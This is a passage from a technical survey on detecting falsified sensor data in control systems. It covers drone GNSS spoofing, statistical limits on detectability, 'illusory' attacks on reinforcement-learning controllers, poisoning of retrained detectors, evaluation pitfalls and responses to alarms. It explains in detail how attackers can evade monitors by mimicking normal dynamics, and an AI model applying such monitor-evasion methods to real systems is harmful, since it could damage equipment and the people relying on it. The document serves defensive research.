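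Sometimes a detector can get an independent reference without another sensor. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, point out that a real attacker can't shift every drone by exactly the same amount, because the false signals come from a few kilometres away instead of from orbit. A signal from a transmitter at distance d travels about q²/(2d) further to a drone that is q metres from the centre of the group. For q = 45 m and d = 5 km, the extra distance is about 20 cm. The attacker can't remove it by delaying the signal, because the delay is the same for every drone.

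In simulation, 16 drones flying straight used this difference to detect the attack in 13–60% of ten-second windows. When they turned in formation and had receivers that measured speed very precisely, they detected it in every window. An attacker can avoid detection mainly by moving the transmitters farther away, and the distance required grows with the square of the group's width.

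## Perturbations that follow normal dynamics and cannot be detected from the data

Suppose an attacker replaces a week of temperature readings with real readings from the same week of another year, and they happen to join smoothly with the data on either side. The changes between readings, the daily cycle and the randomness of the residuals are all normal, because they come from real weather. A monitor that has only this series can't detect the replacement, because the false readings could have occurred that week.

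### Why the detection rate can't exceed the false-alarm rate

A test is any rule that raises an alarm for some sequences of data and not for others. It may be a step-size limit, a neural network or an engineer looking at a graph. Let A be the set of sequences that raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate, P(A), is the probability that a clean sequence falls in A, and the detection rate, Q(A), is the probability that an attacked sequence does. If attacked and clean sequences have the same distribution, then Q(A) = P(A) for every A, and collecting more data doesn't help. A test with a false-alarm rate of 3% then detects 3% of attacks, and a test that detects half of attacks also raises an alarm for half of clean sequences.

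A perturbation is undetectable only if the whole sequence of readings matches normal data, together with the controller's actions and anything else the monitor records. In the first example, the six reported temperatures had the same values as the true ones, but their changed order made the perturbation detectable.

Most attacks match clean data only approximately. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch:

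D = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)],

where the sum covers every possible sequence x. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Any test with false-alarm rate α and detection rate β must satisfy

α ln(α/β) + (1 − α) ln[(1 − α)/(1 − β)] ≤ D.

The left side is zero when β equals α and grows as they move apart, so a small D keeps the detection rate close to the false-alarm rate.

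The divergences add up over independent time steps. If clean residuals follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and an attack shifts their average by v, each step adds v²/(2σ²) to the total. With σ = 0.3 °C and v = 0.03 °C, this comes to 0.005 an hour. The table shows how long the defender must wait at a false-alarm rate of 3%. The last column is for the best possible test, which requires knowing the size and direction of the shift.

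| Detection rate | Smallest D that allows it | Minimum hours, from the bound | Hours with the best test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.037 | 8 | 36 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 112 | 354 |
| 90% | 2.10 | 421 | 1,000 |

The bound is loose in this case, but it applies to every possible test. An attack that adds the same nonzero divergence every hour will eventually be detectable, but if the attacker stops after two days, even the best test has only a 12% chance of detecting it. An attack with zero divergence stays undetectable however long it continues.

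### False observations with the right frequencies

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, applied this limit to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They call an attack perfectly illusory if the controller's observations and actions have exactly the same distribution as without the attack, while the real system behaves differently. An ε-illusory attack allows a KL divergence of up to ε. (Here ε limits how detectable the attack is, not how far it moves each feature.)

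Their smallest example has two states. The system starts in one of them, which we can call A, a third of the time and in the other, B, two-thirds of the time. The controller then has to choose the action that suits the state. The returns in the paper correspond to a reward of 2 for the right action in A, 1/2 for the right action in B, and nothing for a wrong action. Without an attack, the average return is

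1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1.

An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can report the opposite state every time, which cuts the return to 0. But the controller then receives A two-thirds of the time instead of a third, and a simple count exposes the attack. An attacker who wants to keep the normal frequencies can do no worse to the controller than this:

| True state | Reported state | Share of decisions | Reward |
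|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | A | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | B | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The controller receives A a third of the time and B two-thirds of the time, as it should, and no test on the reports can reveal this attack. The controller's average return is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

Attackers can do more harm if they accept some risk of detection. If A makes up 40% of the reports, the return falls from 0.167 to 0.133. The divergence is only 0.0095 per decision, so by the bound above, no test with 3% false alarms could reach a 90% detection rate in fewer than about 220 decisions. If A makes up 53%, the return is 0.067 and the minimum falls to 26 decisions, and with the full swap the minimum is 10.

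The example works only if the controller can't see its true rewards, since it would easily notice an average of 1/6 instead of 1. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the attacker can manipulate the reward signal too, and they note that genuine rewards are often rare or late. The owner of a home battery, however, could eventually notice the loss in the electricity bill.

The attack also depends on randomness in the system. If the system always started in A, a single report of B would prove tampering. Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that some systems allow no perfect illusory attack. In a battery controller's data, an attacker has no room to falsify the clock undetected, little room to falsify the sun's position, and much more to falsify cloud cover and household demand. A good weather forecast from a secure source reduces the room for false weather readings, because it rules out some weather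 that would otherwise be possible.

### Tests in four simulated control tasks

The researchers tried both kinds of attack in four standard simulations: balancing a pole on a moving cart, swinging up a pendulum, and moving a one-legged and a two-legged robot forward. They built the perfect attacks by hand for each simulation. They trained the approximate ones by rewarding the attacker for harming the controller and for producing observations that followed from the previous observation and action.

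The detector was a small neural network that learned the clean dynamics and predicted each next observation. With its threshold set to give 3% false alarms, it detected two existing kinds of attack almost every time, but seldom flagged the trained illusory attacks. The perfect attacks were undetectable by construction.

The researchers derived the detector from CUSUM, which adds up errors over time, but their version only compared each prediction error with a limit. The simulated dynamics are deterministic, so one impossible transition is enough to prove an attack. A trained illusory attack that left small errors at every step could pass this detector. The results don't show whether it would also pass one that added up the errors.

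The trained attacks had another weakness, because they aimed only to make each single transition look right. According to Franzmeyer and colleagues, a complete test has three parts:

1. Check that every observation is one the clean system can produce.
2. Check that each observation follows from the previous observation and action with the right probability.
3. Check that older observations and actions give no further help in predicting the next one.

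The last check can expose an attack that passes the other two, but it needs a lot of data, especially over long stretches. *Illusory Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Jain, 2024) extended the exact limit on detectability to two time steps and still produced an attack that did significant harm. Each added step makes the attacker's calculation harder because the calculation depends on the whole history of observations and actions.

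High-dimensional data make the comparison difficult for both sides. The error of a standard method for estimating such distributions shrinks in proportion to N^(−4/(4+d)), where N is the number of samples and d the number of dimensions. Halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data for one feature and about 430 times as much for 31 features, the number in the battery controller's observation.

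Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed ten graduate students short videos of the cart and the pendulum, and asked whether the system in each video was the same as in an introductory clip. The students called 81–83% of the videos with ordinary attacks suspicious, but only 32% of those with trained illusory attacks. They also called about a third of the clean videos suspicious, so they were no better than chance at spotting the illusory attacks. With only about 100 judgements of each kind, the study could have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The cart videos lasted only ten frames, and an experienced operator with more time might do better.

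### What the attacker needed and gave up

The attacks required control over the controller's observations and the exact rules by which the simulated system moved from one state to the next. To train the approximate attacks, the attacker also practised for three million time steps against a fixed copy of the controller. For a controller that acts once an hour, that is 342 years, so a real attacker would need a good simulator. Sun and colleagues, whose 2025 attack kept false observations consistent with earlier ones, also assume an attacker who has the controller, knows every defence in use and sees the true state in real time.

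Perfect illusory attacks also had no perturbation budget, so the reported states could differ from the true states by as much as the deception required. An attacker limited to 3% of each feature's range, as in the battery experiment, would often be unable to keep reporting a consistent false trajectory once the real system had moved away from it.

Attacks that stayed consistent with normal dynamics also did less harm. With no defence, on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 100 (the most harmful result), the only existing attack that could run in all four simulations scored 87, the trained illusory attack 67 and the perfect illusory attack 57. In the two-state example, the return was 1/6 under the consistent attack instead of 0. Attacks on forecasting models also did less harm when they had to use one perturbation per timestamp.

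An illusory attack can still be the better choice for an attacker who expects a monitor. When the researchers counted a detected attack as harmless, the existing attacks scored close to zero and the trained illusory attacks scored highest.

### When an attacker can change only some readings

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples* (Smirnov, 2024) derives an exact detection threshold for a simpler problem. The clean data are n independent readings from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker sees the readings, then either leaves each one unchanged or moves it up or down by exactly *a*, a value the defender knows.

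What matters is the share of readings that the attacker leaves alone. The threshold for this share is

G(a) = (4/π)[e^(−π²/2a²) − (1/3)e^(−9π²/2a²) + (1/5)e^(−25π²/2a²) − …].

A reliable test exists for large enough n if the attacker must keep the share below G(a). If the share can be even slightly above G(a), the attacker can make the false readings look like a new clean sample, and with enough readings, no test does meaningfully better than guessing.

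The threshold comes from counting readings in bins of width a, coloured alternately white and black along the number line, with a white bin centred on zero. Moving a reading by a always puts it in a bin of the other colour. For a = 2, about 685 of every 1,000 clean readings fall in white bins and 315 in black ones. If the attacker moves every reading by a, the counts swap, and the defender can detect the change. To keep the white count at 685, the attacker has to leave 370 white readings unchanged, which is 37% of the total.

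| Size of each change (standard deviations) | Smallest share left alone | Largest share changed without detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 2 | 37% | 63% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% |

These figures are surprisingly favourable to the attacker, who can move almost every reading by a full standard deviation. This is possible because the attacker sees each reading before choosing how to change it. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random in advance, the readings would become more spread out. Over a year of hourly data, random changes of just over 0.2 standard deviations would raise the average squared reading by three standard errors. An attacker who saw the readings first could change them by 0.6 standard deviations and would need to leave only about one in 700,000 unchanged. Smirnov concludes that perturbations based on the data are much harder to detect than fixed or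 random ones.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to hourly temperatures, because each temperature depends on the previous one. A good predictor's residuals are closer to independent, but changing one reading also changes the residuals after it, so the attacker would have to correct for those changes. The theorem still shows that a large share of false readings doesn't guarantee detection, even with unlimited data.

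### Replays and attacks on the detector itself

Real detectors can miss attacks that fall well short of these limits. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) found that simple forged signals, including replays and constant values, evaded three of four published detectors for industrial plants. The forgeries violated the physics of the plant, so a better test could have detected them.

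To go undetected, a replay has to match the last genuine reading when it starts and agree with sensors that the attacker doesn't control. Erba and Tippenhauer give the example of replacing a security camera's picture with a recording, which may show the wrong weather or daylight. A replay also fails to respond to the controller. If a battery controller makes small random changes to its charging power, a technique called watermarking, the true state of charge will follow them but an old recording won't. Watermarking is less useful against an illusory attack, because the attack's false observations respond to the controller's actions as real ones would.

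Attackers can also target a learned detector's weaknesses. In *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tariq, Le and Woo (2022) found that small perturbations sharply reduced the performance of leading neural-network detectors, in some cases to zero. The perturbations could hide an anomaly or make normal data look anomalous, so an attacker could use them to flood operators with false alarms. If the defender uses a published design, the attacker can build a copy and optimise perturbations against it, as Sokerin and colleagues did with their own detector.

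### Evidence from outside the falsified data

One response is to make the controller less sensitive to false observations, whether or not anyone detects them. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, for example, trains controllers to withstand a worst-case opponent. Older methods of this kind did little against illusory attacks. In simulations by Franzmeyer and colleagues, ATLA, the adversarial training method also used in the battery experiment, lowered the trained attack's score only from 67 to 65, but the perfect attack's score rose from 57 to 65. Adding random noise to the observations worked slightly better, lowering the scores to 59 and 53.

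If the false observations follow the system's true dynamics, even a perfect predictor leaves normal residuals, so a more accurate predictor doesn't solve the problem either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that rely on learned predictions, makes the related point that accurate prediction alone doesn't show that such a system is safe.

The defender can overcome this limit by adding data that the attacker can't change, which Franzmeyer and colleagues call reality feedback. They tested it on the cart and pole by protecting either the cart's readings or the pole's, and training the controller under attack so that it learned to use the protected readings. Protecting the pole's readings helped more. A secure sensor is therefore most useful if it measures something closely related to the controller's task.

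The two-state example shows why even an imperfect sensor helps. Suppose a second sensor, which the attacker can't reach, identifies the true state correctly 90% of the time. Without an attack, it agrees with the reported state 90% of the time. Under the perfect illusory attack, the report is true in only a third of decisions, so agreement falls to

1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.1 ≈ 37%.

The reports still look normal by themselves, but the two sources agree less often. An alarm triggered when they agree on four or fewer of seven decisions would detect the attack 93% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 2.6%. If the second sensor were right only 60% of the time, agreement would fall from 60% to 47%, and the defender would need about 160 decisions to detect the attack as reliably.

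## Assembling the monitor, testing it and responding to alarms

A perfect illusory attack requires access and preparation that many attackers lack, so the checks in the earlier sections are still worth running. A monitor that combines them has to keep false alarms rare enough for people to act on the real ones.

### Ordering the checks

The cheapest and most certain checks should come first. For each new observation, the monitor can run them in this order:

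1. Exact identities: the clock advances by one interval, a timestamp never has two different values, and there is no sunlight when the sun is well below the horizon.
2. Upper and lower limits on step size.
3. Periodic baselines for the hour and season, with a test of the whole daily curve once a day.
4. Residuals from a learned predictor that uses the log of the controller's actions.
5. Accumulated evidence, such as CUSUM totals and tests on large sets of steps.

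A broken identity is close to proof that something has changed the data, so it justifies an immediate response. The later checks give weaker evidence, but the monitor should still run all of them on every observation, because a reading that passes one may fail another. If a reading fails, the predictor should use a substitute for it, or one false value could cause a string of further alarms.

### Dividing the false-alarm allowance

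Suppose the owner of the home battery will tolerate 12 false alarms a year. The expected numbers of false alarms from each check add up even when the checks are correlated, so the defender can divide the 12 among the checks.

| Check | Decisions a year | False alarms allowed a year | Rate per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact identities | 8,760 | 0 | 0 |
| Step-size limits, all features together | 8,760 | 3 | 0.034% |
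| Shape of the daily curve | 365 | 2 | 0.55% |
| Prediction residuals | 8,760 | 3 | 0.034% |
| CUSUM | Continuous | 4 | One per 2,190 hours |

The daily test can have a false-alarm rate 16 times that of the step-size limits because it makes far fewer decisions. If several checks tend to go off together, the owner will see fewer than 12 separate incidents. The defender can then loosen some limits after counting incidents on new clean data.

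The best division depends on what delays and false alarms cost. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) weighs the damage an attack does before detection against the cost of false alarms. For example, suppose a higher CUSUM threshold would prevent two false alarms a year, at €20 each, but delay detection by five hours. If an attack does €30 of damage an hour and happens every other year, the higher threshold would save €40 a year in false alarms but add an average of €75 a year in damage.

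### Testing on whole periods

Test data should come from periods that the defender did not use to build or calibrate the monitor. Testing on randomly chosen hours is misleading because the hours just before and after them, which have almost the same weather, will be in the training data.

Even normal data can change a great deal between periods. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) examined five detectors on SWaT, a dataset from a water-treatment plant built for research. Each detector's limit was the 99th percentile of its errors on normal training data, so it should have flagged about 1% of normal test data. Four of them flagged 78–80%, and the fifth flagged 1.3%.

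The test periods should include storms, holidays, clock changes, missing readings and stuck sensors. If these are too rare in the records, the defender can simulate them, as *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) did by using wind to provoke false alarms in drones. The defender should count alarms caused by faults separately, since an alarm about a stuck thermometer is useful even though nobody attacked it.

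### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose an attacker falsifies 24 of the 8,760 hours in a year, and the monitor detects 90% of attacked hours with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The expected numbers of alarms are

true: 24 × 0.90 ≈ 22
false: 8,736 × 0.01 ≈ 87.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, only about one alarm in five is real. The rate would have to fall to 0.25% for half of the alarms to be real. If an attack happened only once in ten years, about one alarm in 40 would be real at the 1% rate.

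The proportion of false alarms can be higher when alarms are grouped into incidents. If the 24 hours belong to a single attack, the 22 true alarms count as one incident, while the 87 false ones could be up to 87 separate interruptions.

A second, independent check can make alarms much more reliable. If it confirms 90% of real attacks and 10% of false alarms, a confirmation multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by nine, from about 1:4 to about 9:4, so roughly 69% of confirmed alarms are real. The benefit is smaller if both checks make mistakes in the same weather.

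*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) recommends reporting the expected time between false alarms instead of a percentage. A 1% false alarm rate means one false alarm about every four days with hourly readings, but one every 100 seconds with readings every second.

### Lucky hits

A per-sample score measures how many individual readings the monitor labels correctly. Operators usually care more about whether the monitor detects an attack, and how soon. But a monitor can easily detect a long attack by chance. If it raises alarms at random on 3% of time steps, it has a 95% chance of raising at least one during an attack of 100 steps.

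For years, researchers studying time-series anomalies made this worse by using point adjustment, which credits a detector with detecting a whole attack if it flags any part of it. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) reproduced an earlier finding that random scores do extremely well under this rule. On synthetic data, they reached 0.89 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms.

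Random detectors are less likely to do well on newer scores, provided that researchers report a single run. Lyu also tested the effect of trying 41 random or otherwise uninformative detectors and reporting the best result. That result came within 10% of the best real detector's on 98% of the series when measured by affiliation F1, a popular score, but on only 8% when measured by scores based on the area under the precision–recall curve.

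Many scores also ignore how false alarms are spread out. *DQE* (2026) points out that one long false alarm often scores the same as several short ones with the same total duration, though the short ones interrupt the operator more often.

A test report should give the number of attacks caught, the detection delay, the false alarms per day and a per-sample score. It should also give the same figures for a detector that raises the same number of alarms at random.

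### A digital-twin study with event-level results

A digital twin is a model that runs alongside a physical system and predicts how that system should behave. Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Digital Twin Degradation*, trained one on normal data to predict sensor readings using the previous 50 time steps. Their detector summarises the residuals for predictions up to ten steps ahead, scores how unusual they are, and adds up the scores with CUSUM. They also tested the detector when the twin received its data ten steps late.

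| Dataset | Twin's data | Attacks detected | Average delay (steps) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | On time | 35 of 35 | 22 | 1.38% |
| SWaT | Late | 35 of 35 | 26 | 1.65% |
| HAI, an industrial control system | On time | 48 of 50 | 28 | 0.48% |
| HAI | Late | 49 of 50 | 44 | 1.67% |
| BATADAL, a simulated water network | On time | 2 of 5 | 10 | 0.50% |
| BATADAL | Late | 4 of 5 | 12 | 1.67% |

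Attacks detected, delay and false alarms are the right things to report, but the perfect score on SWaT is less impressive than it looks. One alarm at any time during an attack counted as detection. After raising an alarm, the detector keeps it on for 10 steps and cannot raise another for the next 50, so it can start at most one alarm every 60 steps, a rate of 1.67%. With late data, the false-alarm rate was at or near this maximum on all three datasets.

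A timer that switched an alarm on for 10 steps out of every 60, without looking at the data, would catch every attack longer than 50 steps, with an average delay of about 21 steps. Even at the 1.38% rate for SWaT with data on time, it would catch every attack longer than about 62 steps, with an average delay of 27 steps, compared with the detector's delay of 22.

The frequent alarms are probably due to the CUSUM settings, an allowance of 0.05 standard deviations and a threshold of 3. If clean scores were independent and followed a bell curve, these settings would cause a false alarm about every ten steps, compared with one every 465 steps for the common settings of 0.5 and 5.

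The HAI result with on-time data is stronger evidence. The detector raised a false alarm only about once every 208 steps, and a timer that raised alarms at that rate would need an average of 94 steps to hit a long attack. On BATADAL, the detector made two more detections when data arrived late. Kampourakis and colleagues suggest that the late data made attacks easier to see, but the false-alarm rate also more than tripled, so the extra detections may have been luck.

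The study did not test an attacker who knew the detector or could alter the twin. The researchers expect a perturbation of a single reading to go undetected. They also don't report the number of false alarms per day. If each step lasted one second, the 1.38% false alarm rate would mean about 1,200 false alarms a day.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the monitor

Testing a monitor on a set of prepared attacks gives little evidence of how it will perform against an attacker who adapts. Urbina and colleagues attacked the acidity control in a real water-treatment testbed. A simple model of the process, combined with CUSUM, detected every ordinary attack they tried. They then gave the attacker the model, the test and the alarm threshold. With the simple model, this attacker could keep the CUSUM total below the threshold and still push the pH below 5 in less than three minutes, making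 the water acidic enough to damage the plant's filters and pipes. With the best model they tried, reaching that pH took more than five minutes.

An attacker designed to evade the monitor has a detection rate of zero, so the researchers measure harm instead. For each threshold, they plot the most damage an undetected attacker can do per unit of time against the expected time between false alarms. The better monitor allows less damage at the same rate of false alarms.

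They also used this method on a water tank. The attacker reported the level as rising more slowly than it was, so that the controller would keep filling the tank until it overflowed. A plain limit on each residual prevented a spill only when it was set so low that it caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented a spill with one false alarm every 170 minutes, or more than eight a day. That estimate is rough, because eight hours of attack-free data would contain only about three false alarms at that rate.

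The researchers recommend using real operating data to count false alarms, and testbeds or simulations to measure harm. For the home battery, the defender could count false alarms in several years of real data and use a simulator to find the attack that raises the electricity bill most without triggering an alarm.

An attacker doesn't have to avoid every alarm. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) also describes "hidden" attacks, which cause alarms exactly as often as normal operation does. An operator who expects a false alarm every four days may ignore the alarms from such an attack. The defender should test the monitor against both hidden attacks and attacks that cause no alarms, and measure the harm to the whole system. Zhang and colleagues surveyed sensor attacks on vehicles and found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection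 or localisation against systems that combine several sensors.

### Keeping the baseline current

A rising false-alarm rate is often the first sign that a baseline is out of date. The defender can raise the alarm limits to restore the old rate, but the monitor may then miss attacks. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), recalibrating a detector on newer data restored its false-alarm rate but not its ability to detect anomalies, so the model needed retraining. After any update, the defender should therefore count false alarms and also rerun a stored set of test attacks.

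New training data may include an attack that nobody noticed. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) points out that most studies assume clean training data, which is often a weak assumption in practice. A small amount of falsified data can greatly change a strict limit. For example, 24 hours of false data make up 0.27% of a year's baseline. A step-size limit at the 99.9th percentile depends on the largest 0.1% of steps, so the attacker's steps alone could set it.

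Monitors that retrain automatically are easier to corrupt, because an attacker can change a sensor's readings gradually so that each retraining accepts slightly more abnormal data as normal. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) and *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) both study this attack. Keeping the original baseline helps expose it, since each update may look harmless even when the latest baseline is obviously different from the first.

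### Checking that timestamps are true

All these checks depend on knowing when each reading was taken. In the earlier example, where the temperature peaked four hours late, the attacker could have produced the same false curve by delaying true readings and changing their timestamps. Digital signatures that cover only the temperature values would not reveal this, because every value is genuine.

Much shorter delays matter in driving. In *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks*, Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested four systems that combine camera and LiDAR data to find vehicles. They used recordings from real roads and delayed the data from one of the two sensors. The table shows the share of vehicles each system found in city traffic.

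| System and how it combines the sensors | No delay | Camera 0.2 s late | LiDAR 0.2 s late | LiDAR 1.6 s late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOCs: matches objects found by each sensor | 84% | 22% | 20% | 6% |
| Frustum ConvNet: uses the camera to select LiDAR points | 67% | 21% | 21% | 7% |
| EPNet: combines internal features | 89% | 80% | 23% | 9% |
| VirConv-L: combines the raw data | 83% | 81% | 76% | 74% |

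A car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in 0.2 seconds, so two sensors that are out of sync by that much place it in different positions. CLOCs and Frustum ConvNet process one sensor's data before using the other's, and can't recover from the mismatch. VirConv-L has all the raw data and was much less affected.

Accurate timestamps would reveal a simple delay, but an attacker on the vehicle's network may be able to disturb the clocks too. *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* therefore compares the content of the camera and LiDAR streams. A neural network converts recent frames from both into a common form, and the detector looks for the best-matching sequence of camera-LiDAR pairs. Normally, each camera frame best matches the LiDAR frame with the same timestamp. If it matches an older one, the LiDAR stream may be running ahead or the camera stream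 may be late. The AUC was about 95% when the attacker shifted one stream and 92% for most attacks on both. If an attacker delayed both streams equally, they would still match, so detecting the delay would require an independent clock.

A controller that runs once an hour can use simpler protection. The sensor signs each reading together with its timestamp and a serial number, and the controller records the arrival time on its own clock. A missing or repeated serial number, or an unusually long delay, raises an alarm.

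### Choosing a response

Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm a response would prevent and C the cost of responding needlessly. The response is worthwhile if

pH > (1 − p)C.

When one alarm in five is real, responding to every alarm is worthwhile on average only if the harm prevented by responding to a real alarm (H) is more than four times the harm caused by responding to a false one (C). This favours low-disruption, reversible responses to a single alarm and more disruptive ones after confirmation.

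| Response | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last trusted value | Immediate, needs no equipment | The value soon becomes outdated |
| Switch to an independent sensor | Keeps the controller working normally | A second sensor, perhaps less accurate |
| Restrict actions | Limits harm from any cause | Lost performance |
| Fall back to a simple controller | Can ignore all suspect inputs | Larger loss of performance |
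| Call a person | Can investigate the cause | Slow, and each false alarm takes time |

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (*Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*, 2024) distinguish repairs that keep the normal controller, such as dropping a suspect sensor, from those that switch to a dedicated recovery controller. They found only 30 papers on recovery published from 2014 to 2023, far fewer than on detection.

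Holding the last trusted value after an alarm can cause a larger error than accepting the false reading. With the temperature statistics used earlier, the true temperature typically moves 1.2 °C from the held value in one hour, 1.7 °C in two and 2.9 °C in six. An attacker who can shift the reading by at most 1.2 °C would therefore typically cause a smaller error than a value held for more than an hour. After the first hour, a secure forecast or the normal value for the time of day and season is a better substitute. For the battery's charge, the monitor can update the last trusted value from the log of charging and discharging.

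*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) tested switching to independent sensors in a simulated vehicle that used LiDAR to find its position. The defence compares the vehicle's direction and speed according to LiDAR with those from motion sensors, which false LiDAR points don't affect. When it raises an alarm, it discards the LiDAR position, navigates by the motion sensors alone, and restarts the LiDAR system after the attack. It detected 97% of attacks, and 96% of its alarms were real, although the second figure would fall where attacks are rare. The defence prevented large position errors, but the researchers had tuned it in simulation and say that tuning it for an unknown route is difficult.

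The battery controller could charge and discharge at 1 kW instead of 5 kW, so a wrong decision would move 80% less energy. A simple fallback controller could follow the trusted clock and a stored tariff, and ignore weather data.

The time available also limits the choice of response. *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) calculates how long a system can stay safe under an undetected attack, so that designers can time the response accordingly. If acidity can reach a damaging level in three minutes, an operator who needs ten minutes to arrive can't be the only safeguard.

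### Attackers who want an alarm

*Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) points out that an attacker can make residuals larger to cause false alarms as well as smaller to avoid detection. Causing a false alarm is usually easier, since one absurd reading is enough, and the automatic response to the alarm may itself cause the harm the attacker wanted.

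If the monitor switches the home battery off for 24 hours after each alarm, twelve false alarms a year would reduce the battery's annual saving by about 3%. But an attacker could eliminate the saving by triggering one alarm a day, each with a single false reading. In the CityLearn experiment, falsifying the readings in every hour of the year removed only about 70% of the saving.

Attackers can also exploit other responses to an alarm. If the monitor holds the last trusted temperature, an attacker can trigger an alarm at dawn so that the controller doesn't respond to the afternoon heat. If the monitor switches to a backup sensor, an attacker who controls the backup has a reason to trigger an alarm about the main sensor. Repeated alarms can also persuade people to turn the monitor off. One of the scores in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) accounts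 for this by assuming that operators may disable a detector after its first false alarm, so that it misses any later attack.

Even accidental false alarms can be disruptive when the response is automatic. In the drone tests with simulated wind, an older method triggered needless recovery manoeuvres that delayed missions by more than 10% on average. DeLorean, a method that first works out which sensors are under attack, reduced these needless recoveries by a factor of four.

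The defender can limit the damage by making automatic responses expire and by requiring confirmation from an independent source before the disruptive ones. The defender should also test what happens when an attacker triggers each response at the worst possible moment. *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection* (2024), which studies a defence that restarts the controller after an alarm, treats false alarms as an increase in the rate of attacks, because they affect performance in the same way. If a response does more harm in this test than the attack it is meant to stop, the defender should replace it with a milder one.
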